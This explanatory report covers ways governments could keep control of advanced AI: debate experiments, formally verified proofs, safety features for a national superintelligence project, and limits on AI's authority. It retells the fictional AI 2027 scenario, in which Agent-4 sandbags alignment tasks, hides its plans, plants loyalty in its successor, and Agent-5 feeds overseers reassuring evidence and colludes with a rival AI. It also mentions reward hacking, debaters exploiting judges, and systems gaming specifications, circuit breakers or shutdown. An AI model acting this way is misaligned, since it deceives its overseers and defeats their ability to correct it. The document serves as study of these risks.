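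Debate between two opposed AI advisers raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the subject, so debate helped people to correct themselves. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer, whether right or wrong, produced no improvement. This supports giving an official two opposed advisers instead of one. But even with two, the judges were wrong about 42% of the time when choosing between only two statements. The best method with several human judges, a weighted vote, reached 65.3%.

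Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges, which matters for any plan to have a weaker AI check a stronger one. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested whether judges do better when two AI advisers cooperate instead of debating. The advisers worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge assessed the consensus they reached. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. Cooperation also seems riskier than debate when both advisers make the same mistake, because neither will argue against it.

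Debate would also fail if the debaters colluded, as any rival AI systems might, and Engels and colleagues did not address that problem. Even without collusion, a debater could learn which arguments persuade people, true or not. Carro and colleagues report that in another 2026 experiment, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. A further experiment that year found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. Debate training may therefore make models more honest in some ways and more manipulative in others.

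None of these experiments tested human judges against a superintelligence. Claude Opus 4.5 had more knowledge of the subjects than the participants did, but the researchers limited each of its turns to 100 words, and it had no information about what the judges believed beforehand. A more capable system with months to study a particular minister would be a harder test. But a real minister could also take more time than the participants had, consult staff and ask for documents, which would make the test easier.

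*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that stronger debaters improve the accuracy of AI judges only modestly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production, though companies may do so without publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

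### Proofs that a weak checker can confirm

A weak overseer is much more likely to succeed in mathematics, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. Each step in a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fairly small program, called a kernel, can check it mechanically. A kernel that works properly rejects an invalid step regardless of the author's intelligence or motives, even if the step would persuade a person.

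In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, so someone reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 12 years to finish it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard could still say that it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

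The same method works on software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a team working with the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are more than 10^240 inputs that are just 100 bytes long. The proofs cover every input up to a size limit.

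EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee the test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee covers 239 entry points to the libraries and does not rule out other bugs in them. It also assumes that the programs do one thing at a time and that the chip and operating system behave as the team's model describes. The work took a few weeks and, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), produced 180 million lines.

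This weakens the reply that Alfonseca and colleagues gave in 2016, when their example of formal verification was train scheduling. The restricted class of verifiable programs now includes a good deal of ordinary software. The approach also avoids the halting problem, as described above, because the checker does not have to decide whether every program is safe. The AI must supply a proof, and the checker approves the program only after confirming it. Anthropic published specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove, and a cautious overseer could decline to use those targets.

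The people in charge still have to understand what the AI has proved. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which no person needs to read. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the behaviour of the chip. Experts have to get all of these lines right, about 650 pages at 40 lines to a page, because an error there could make the guarantee worthless.

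Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification, the exact statement of what the software must do. A useless program can satisfy a careless specification. For example, if the specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An honest developer would notice the mistake and fix it, but a system trying to evade control could look for such mistakes and exploit them. Officials therefore can't safely leave the specification to the system they are checking, although a different AI could help them look for loopholes.

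### Questions that cannot be put as theorems

A government could reasonably ask for a proof that tax software applies the formula in the statute, or that a program controlling an AI system's network access permits only connections on an approved list. In both cases, someone can specify exactly what the program should do with its inputs. Such proofs could also make other controls more reliable. They would not protect against a bribed technician or a faulty chip, because they assume that the staff are honest and the hardware works.

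Many of the questions that matter most to governments cannot be stated as formal theorems. A proof checker cannot confirm that a foreign state will keep a treaty, that a new benefit will reduce poverty, or that an AI adviser has mentioned every option it considered. Someone could write a mathematical model of the treaty and prove that cooperation is the other state's best strategy within it. Even if the proof is flawless, the model might leave out something important, such as a rebellious army that the foreign leader has to contend with.

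The question of whether an AI system will harm people is just as hard to formalise. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes an operation called HarmHumans without having to define it. A government that wanted to verify an AI model would need an exact definition that distinguishes a surgeon's cut from an attacker's and covers harm that takes decades to appear. It would then have to prove that a very large set of learned numbers produces no harmful behaviour in any situation the model might meet. The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries concern software that people can describe precisely, and give no guarantee about the model that wrote them.

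Officials can sometimes separate the parts of a decision that can be proved correct from the rest. Suppose an AI system recommends how to operate a reservoir during a storm. Engineers can verify that the gate software stays within its limits, and meteorologists can compare the system's past forecasts with the rain that fell. Elected officials would still have to choose between flooding farmland and risking a town. Dividing the decision this way reduces what they have to take on trust, provided someone other than the AI makes sure the list of options is complete.

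## Plans for a superintelligence project run by the US government

A government that ran the country's leading AI project itself would have custody of the system. It could refuse to use anything it had not verified, and it would not need any company's cooperation.

### From soft control to full nationalisation

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that superintelligence could well arrive before the end of the decade. He predicted that national security agencies would eventually recognize its importance, and that the government would then take over the research. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people at every kind of intellectual work. Two years later,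 private companies still train the strongest American models.

The government could also gain control piece by piece, which is often called soft nationalisation. The companies would stay private, but officials might place inspectors inside them, require approval for large training runs, restrict their customers or choose some of their directors. One precedent is from the 2008 financial crisis, when the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, although both still had private shareholders. Buying the AI companies outright would be much harder, because some belong to corporations worth trillions of dollars and many officials believe competition keeps the United States ahead.

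In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) propose that companies build the AI while a government department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises them and closely monitors security, control and the chain of command. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and people who build data centres. They favour this arrangement because most of the energy, defence and security specialists, some of them government employees, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day.

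Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers the extreme case, in which the government has moved all AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should do this, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a US-led partnership with allies, because a purely national project would concentrate power and someone could use it to undermine democracy.

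If the government took charge of the engineers, it would solve only the first of Bostrom's two problems, which is controlling the people who build the AI. That would not by itself make the AI any easier to control.

### What the Manhattan Project can and cannot teach

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what a state can gain by developing a dangerous technology itself. The government owned the factories that made the uranium and plutonium, so no company could sell a bomb. It gathered many of the best physicists in a few places, where they could solve problems quickly and the army could watch them. To keep the project secret, it did not tell most workers what they were making.

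Secrecy also kept out people who might have asked useful questions. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. An Interim Committee then advised him on nuclear matters. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members, and it did not have to follow their recommendations. Other scientists on the project objected to using the bomb against Japan but could not force a reconsideration. Meanwhile, the secrecy that had kept Truman uninformed did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing designs to the Soviet Union.

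*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project began partly because its founders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned, but the project continued. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several of its scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. They had accepted, for example, a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

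A nuclear bomb is a misleading model for controlling AI because it has no aims. It stays in its bunker until somebody moves it, it behaves the same whether or not inspectors are watching, and a more powerful bomb is no harder to guard. Having custody of a bomb is therefore very close to controlling it. A superintelligent system with its own aims might try to get around its guards, and a more capable system would be better at doing so.

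Nuclear weapons and AI systems also differ in how people use them. Harris and Harris point out that the people who operate a nuclear weapon have few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, and codes and keys can control all of them. An AI system accepts instructions in ordinary language and can respond in countless ways, so a code that authenticates the order does not determine what the system will do. A bomb can also deter an enemy while in storage, but an AI system is useless unless people act on its output, and each use gives the system an opportunity to influence them if it has that goal.

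Harris and Harris admit that a superintelligence with goals different from ours probably could not be contained in the long run. They base their assessment on interviews with 12 current and former researchers at leading AI companies, who typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10% and 80%. Twelve interviews are not a representative survey, and a range that wide mostly shows that nobody knows the odds. Harris and Harris are still optimistic that researchers can solve the problem well enough for a national project.

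### Priorities and safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse says a government project should have four priorities but describes only three. The first is to keep assessing how hard alignment is. For example, deception that persists in each new model suggests alignment is hard, while a remedy that keeps working as models grow suggests it is easier. The second is to remain willing to abandon the race if the project finds that it cannot build AGI safely. The third is to plan from the start for what to do if the project succeeds, including how the United States could use its advantage without violence and without provoking an attack.

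She then proposes seven safety features. The table lists the main threats each feature addresses and how well it would work against an AI much more capable than the project's staff.

| Feature | Main threats | If the AI is much more capable than the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Careless staff, managers who bury bad news | Passes on only what people or tests have noticed |
| Pause protocols | The AI, careless staff | Work if the AI is still confined and someone has a reason to act |
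| Board oversight | Ambitious officials, careless managers | The board can still refuse, but may be unable to judge the evidence |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Careless staff, ambitious officials | Weak, because auditors need to understand what they audit |
| Geopolitics division | Spies, ambitious officials, foreign threats | Works if it does not depend on the AI for its analysis |
| Verification project | Foreign governments that break an agreement | Helps to make a pause last, if the technology is ready in time |
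| Automated research plan | The AI, careless staff | Limits on access and speed help, but human review may not |

Information escalation means getting bad news to people who can act on it. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prearranged list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system reduced the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to an expert panel anonymously, through a representative.

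The pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The request would go through one duty officer, who would have no contact with the model during the shift, so the model could not talk the officer out of it. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. A spy could abuse this power by raising false alarms to slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because the staff closest to the model may be the first to see a danger. The president could also order a halt. The data centre would have no outside connections, so a remote switch would not work and the order would have to go through the duty officer.

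Planned checkpoints would matter more than emergency pauses. The technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe) before training a large model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project and before giving it any new access. The project would not take a step unless the team could make the case for it, which is the same cautious strategy drug regulators follow.

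A board of civilian experts would judge these safety cases. It would need a supermajority to let the project past a checkpoint, and Congress would make its decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse partly models the board's composition on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three people from one party. The Department of Energy can reject that board's recommendations, so she wants the new board to have more power. To keep it from becoming a danger itself, she would let it decide only whether a step was technically safe, and leave strategy and diplomacy to others.

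An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Another team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps this team separate from the people who manage the risks, because someone who wants the project to continue may be tempted to give a low estimate. She also suggests that the team could use the project's own AI models as forecasters if the board agrees. This would be dangerous with a model much more capable than its overseers, because the model would be helping to decide whether people should trust it.

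The geopolitics division would track China's progress. It would be separate from the teams building the AI, because those teams could exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. It would also prepare for theft of the model weights, threats of war, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The verification project would develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no such trace in a data centre. The project would therefore work on chips that can enforce agreed limits.

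The last feature, the automated research plan, governs the use of AI to do AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI speeds up the work 30 times, people may need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. In that case, a team of 100 reviewers would have to grow to 3,000. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up. The limit deals with Wiener's worry about speed, but it doesn't help if the reviewers cannot understand the work no matter how much time they have.

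The features most likely to keep working despite a large capability gap are those that only require somebody to say no. Those that depend on detecting a problem become weaker, because a capable model might hide its abilities during tests. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this, and concludes that following her rules would delay AGI until scientists can make convincing safety cases for systems more capable than themselves. The plan would thus keep the government in control mostly by preventing a large capability gap, which would work only if the people in charge were willing to wait.

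### A fictional committee in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which a committee has to make this choice. Forecasters wrote it by repeatedly asking themselves what would happen next. It cannot show that a real committee would lose control, but it is detailed enough for readers to identify the decisions and assumptions that matter.

In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain leads the world in AI. In February 2027 the president considers nationalising it but settles for stricter security rules, which come too late to stop China from stealing the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers.

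By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does roughly a year of thinking every week. Its training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but indirect. When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. OpenBrain's safety team writes a memo, which someone leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The government creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders only after the leak.

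Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The story then continues in two alternative versions.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is as disloyal as before. It designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 arranges for the committee to see reassuring evidence. Senior officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. By mid-2028 people still have to approve its major decisions, but they almost always do. This looks like passive loss of control, although an AI system is actively causing it. Agent-5 later makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

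In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but engineers lock the memory that its copies share, so the copies have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated earlier versions of Agent-4. These versions contradict each other because they cannot coordinate their answers, and the contradictions persuade OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

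The researchers then build a less capable model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can follow. It makes AI research 20 times faster, while Agent-4 made it 70 times faster. To avoid falling behind China, the president uses the Defense Production Act, an emergency economic law, to move most of the computing power of the other leading American companies into the project. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 the project has a superintelligence, Safer-4, that appears to be aligned. But AI systems wrote most of the safety case and the tests, so people remain in control only if the earlier models were trustworthy.

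### Why the committee loses control

Several assumptions combine to defeat the committee in the race ending:

- **The warning is ambiguous.** Clear proof might have changed the vote. On the other hand, Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all.
- **China is close behind.** With a lead of only two months, even a short pause seems dangerous.
- **The people deciding have a stake in the answer.** The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, notes that the company's leaders and senior defence officials would lose a lot of power by slowing down.
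- **The committee arrives late.** OpenBrain already relies on Agent-4 for its research and even its cybersecurity.
- **The monitors are weaker than the system they watch.** Agent-4 thinks in a form that neither people nor Agent-3 can read.
- **Agent-4 succeeds where people failed.** It finds a way to give its successor the goals it wants, and hides this work from OpenBrain.
- **No rival system exposes it.** The copies of Agent-4 share an aim, and the Chinese system that understands what is happening prefers to make a deal.

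The government could change some of these before a crisis. For example, it could create the committee earlier or appoint members who had nothing to lose from a pause. It could also change the voting rule. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the project would need a supermajority to begin using a new model internally or to resume after a pause. If that meant two-thirds, six votes out of ten would not have been enough, and the project would have had to stop. If the rules had also required a safety case, the inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to stop. A determined president could ask Congress to relax these rules, but that would take time and might attract public attention.

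The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since questioned two of its premises. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, whereas the scenario has one dominant company. A committee with authority only over OpenBrain could not stop the other companies, although their systems might help to expose Agent-4. It also suggests that Agent-4 might resist being shut down, which would make the slowdown ending too optimistic.

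Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending to show how people might most plausibly stay in control from such a bad starting point, and they say they do not endorse many of the choices in it. Even if everything goes well, a small group of executives and officials ends up commanding a superintelligence. Harris and Harris regard that as a separate way for a national project to fail, because the people in charge could use the system for themselves.

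### Racing and the willingness to stop

Competition with China is the main argument for putting the government in charge. American companies also compete with one another, and each has reason to fear that pausing will help a less cautious rival. A single project could set one threshold for stopping and apply it everywhere. It could also protect its work better than a company could, because the government has counterintelligence agencies. Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no real lead as long as China can steal what American companies develop.

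A lead gives the government time to be careful. A project that is a year ahead can pause for three months and keep a nine-month lead, if its rival continues at the same pace. OpenBrain, with a lead of two months, would be a month behind after the same pause. In the slowdown ending, the government makes up some of the lost time with computing power taken from other companies, which OpenBrain could not have done on its own.

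The same competition could lead the leaders of a government project to ignore its warnings. If the project's purpose is to beat China, they may regard every delay as a failure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that a national project would alarm other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that those countries might respond by racing and cutting corners on safety. The specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it, so secrecy would not prevent this response. The project might then help create the close race that makes stopping seem impossible.

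The fear of losing to China is a good reason to continue only if American officials are fairly confident that they will control the system they build. If they cannot control it, finishing first does not give the United States an advantage over China. Evidence of misalignment should make officials less confident of control, which weakens the argument for continuing.

Supporters of racing argue that an American pause would not stop China. A Chinese system could harm the United States if it escaped its developers' control or if they used it against the country. Harris and Harris found no national security professional who took cooperation with China seriously. They blame a lack of trust, citing, for example, China's reported unwillingness to discuss its nuclear build-up. Any agreement would need technical means of verifying compliance, which they expect to take years to develop. They favour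 efforts to slow China down, including covert ones. They also want better intelligence about Chinese AI, partly so that the United States can choose not to build a superintelligence it could not control.

Whether a pause is practical therefore depends a good deal on preparations that take time. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that engineers could build convincing prototypes of treaty-enforcing chips in about 18 months of concerted work. If they started in December 2026, they would finish in mid-2028. Manufacturers would then have to produce the chips, and governments would have to agree to use them.

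The AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest that this may be too late. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can fully take over coding at a leading company from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. In November, every contributor to the group's latest update thought that, unless somebody deliberately slowed development a great deal, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, the year the fictional committee meets. The forecasts have moved in both directions and could easily be wrong, but a government that waits for them to be proved right would have to create its board, write its rules and negotiate with China during the crisis.

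## The proposal to limit what AI is allowed to do

A government could also try to keep control by limiting what it lets AI systems do, however capable they become. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

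### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Intelligence achieves little without such means. For example, a brilliant physicist locked in a prison cell has less power than the guard.

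An AI system needs more than intelligence to do much in the world. It might need passwords, network connections, money, legal authority or machinery. Institutions hold most of these and decide how much to hand over. A bank can let a model read loan applications without letting it move money, and a court can let one summarise evidence without letting it pass sentence.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In the danger they describe, an AI system gains power as it becomes more capable, and people then lose control of it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by denying capable systems enough power to cause a catastrophe.

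If this proposal works, a government can control an AI system that its officials do not understand. The officials may be unable to follow the AI's reasons for proposing a payment, but they can check whether it has the password needed to make one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people, because people can use AI themselves. They accept that a person playing chess with a computer can hardly do better than copy its moves, but they think few important tasks depend so heavily on rapid calculation. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep overall control.

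The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that a system could be far more intelligent than people even if nobody can define intelligence precisely. Size is also hard to define, since it could mean height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Good's difficulty also applies to comparing AI with people who use AI, because an official who needs a system's help to match it has to trust that help.

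### Tools from older industries

Narayanan and Kapoor see only a limited role for two common approaches to control. One is to train a model well and then leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action. With the second, they expect the person to start approving actions without checking them, or the organisation to lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use to control other complex systems.

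The principle of least privilege, from cybersecurity, gives each person or program only the access needed for its task. A hospital might let a billing clerk see which treatments a patient received but not the psychiatrist's notes, so a dishonest clerk could do only limited damage. A government could require every agency that uses AI to follow this principle. A system that drafts replies to taxpayers might have access only to the file it is working on, and only until the reply is finished. The rule sometimes conflicts with relying on a model's own judgement, because a model may need extensive personal information to tell whether a user has bad intentions, which it would not have under least privilege.

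Audits check whether a system does what its developer says it does. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Evaluators could judge the tool by its results without knowing how it worked, just as people can judge a central bank by its record on inflation.

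Fail-safes put a system into a safe state when something breaks. Many nuclear reactors use electromagnets to hold their control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction, even if nobody has noticed a problem. An AI system's permissions could similarly lapse every evening unless an official renewed them.

Circuit breakers halt operations when a measurement crosses a limit fixed in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The exchanges do not have to know why prices are falling. A benefits agency could cut off an AI system that approved twice the usual number of payments in an hour. However, a capable system might learn where the limit was and stay just below it, so circuit breakers are better at stopping sudden harm than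 gradual harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making an AI system's actions reversible where possible. When an agency's AI deletes a file, for example, the agency could keep a copy for 30 days to give staff time to notice a mistake.

### An AI that advises on a power grid

Suppose a regional grid operator uses an AI system to plan which power stations should run. The AI receives the grid's measurements through a one-way link, with a transmitter at the control centre and only a receiver at the AI's end. Its recommendations appear on a separate screen. It has no account on the control system, so it cannot start a generator or open a switch.

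The staff may not know why the AI recommends a plan, but they can check whether the plan is safe. Suppose its plan sends 900 megawatts through a line that can carry 1,000. Grid operators normally want a plan to survive the sudden loss of any single line. An ordinary program calculates that if a neighbouring line failed, another 200 megawatts would shift onto this one, for a total of 1,100. The operator rejects the plan and uses older software's plan, which costs 2% more in fuel. If she had accepted the AI's plan and the neighbouring line had failed, automatic relays could still have disconnected the overloaded line, though that might have caused a blackout.

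She has control as long as refusing has only minor consequences. But the company might later dismiss its human planners, let the older software go out of date and run the grid so close to its limits that only the AI could keep it stable. She would still have the legal right to refuse, but refusing could black out a city. This would be passive loss of control. A regulator could guard against it by making the company run the grid without the AI for one day a month. With these invented figures, that would add less than 0.1% to the fuel bill.

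The safety check also covers only the plan for running the power stations. If the AI advised the company to postpone repairs or replace the program that checks its plans, no line would be overloaded that day, but the harm might appear years later.

### What changed in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position when they announced a new research organisation called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, the most neglected.

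They criticise people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a belief they attribute to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and expect AI to fit around them. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. A government that tries to keep control by limiting AI's authority depends on the institutions that grant that authority. An agency that takes two years to approve a new rule, for example, may be setting permissions for systems that its staff no longer use.

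The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, the process Good imagined, in which AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor said little about it in 2025. They argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable grid adviser would still have no account on the control system. They admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct unless and until there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. In November, the first question on STABL's research agenda was how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

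Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, describes one of their tests. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do the research and write a paper. It ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, did not go back when a method failed and left much of its time and computing power unused. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

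Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have since appeared. Some experts also thought tighter instructions and checks would fix part of the problem. Companies' own figures are mixed too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models (inference). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that delegating work to AI is already speeding up the company's AI development, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its successor on its own.

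AI companies would also find least privilege unusually hard to apply to their own research. A power company can keep its AI adviser off the control network, but an AI that does a laboratory's research needs access to code, chips and other models. It may even need access to the software that monitors it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) records agreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and three contributors to the *AI 2027* scenario that current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, technology companies, nuclear weapons or government decisions. The more research a company automates, the harder it will be to keep AI from controlling the data centres it uses.

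### Gaining power through advice

An AI adviser might gain power through the officials who follow its advice, and it would be much more dangerous if it could persuade them to lift the limits on it. The AI Futures Project expects that companies with a superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape, which might include the rules meant to limit AI. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will give less and less power to its users and take more for itself.

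Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think experiments on persuasion have proved little because the participants had little to lose. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could give a £20 bonus to charity. Persuading someone to make that donation is much easier than persuading a guard to release a prisoner.

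Even if they are right, an AI adviser might gain authority without anyone acting against their own interests. A minister who gives an AI wider access because it shortens her department's waiting lists is acting in her own interest, and perhaps in the public's. Her successor may have equally good reasons to extend that access. After ten such decisions, the system could have far more authority than any of the ministers would have granted at once.

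Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself on less critical tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This would catch a system that misbehaved openly, but one that hid its aims would have a good record, so people would give it more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to help people detect it.

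### Competition to grant more authority

Limits on AI usually have a drawback, like the extra 2% spent on fuel in the grid example. A company or agency that dropped its limits might work faster than its rivals and put pressure on them to drop theirs. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters will therefore set the pace. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". X took it offline only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

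People can also start relying on AI without their institutions' permission. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The figures probably measure different habits, but they show how little the two sides agree even about current use. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, a hospital's official permissions may not reflect how much its doctors rely on AI.

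Narayanan and Kapoor reply that industries have often competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation can end this by making companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Their precedents include steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. In self-driving cars, the more aggressive Cruise fell behind the cautious Waymo, largely because Cruise lost its licence. They also see no straightforward reason for countries to race, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of accidents turned the public in many countries against nuclear power.

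They acknowledge that social media turned out differently. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. An AI that gives slightly bad advice to thousands of officials would be more like social media than like a car.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious omission for a national government, because an army that pauses to check its AI may lose to one that does not, and the United States has already relied heavily on AI in war. The anonymous essay *ai is not normal technology* (2026) adds that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is a normal technology.

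### Access that nobody granted

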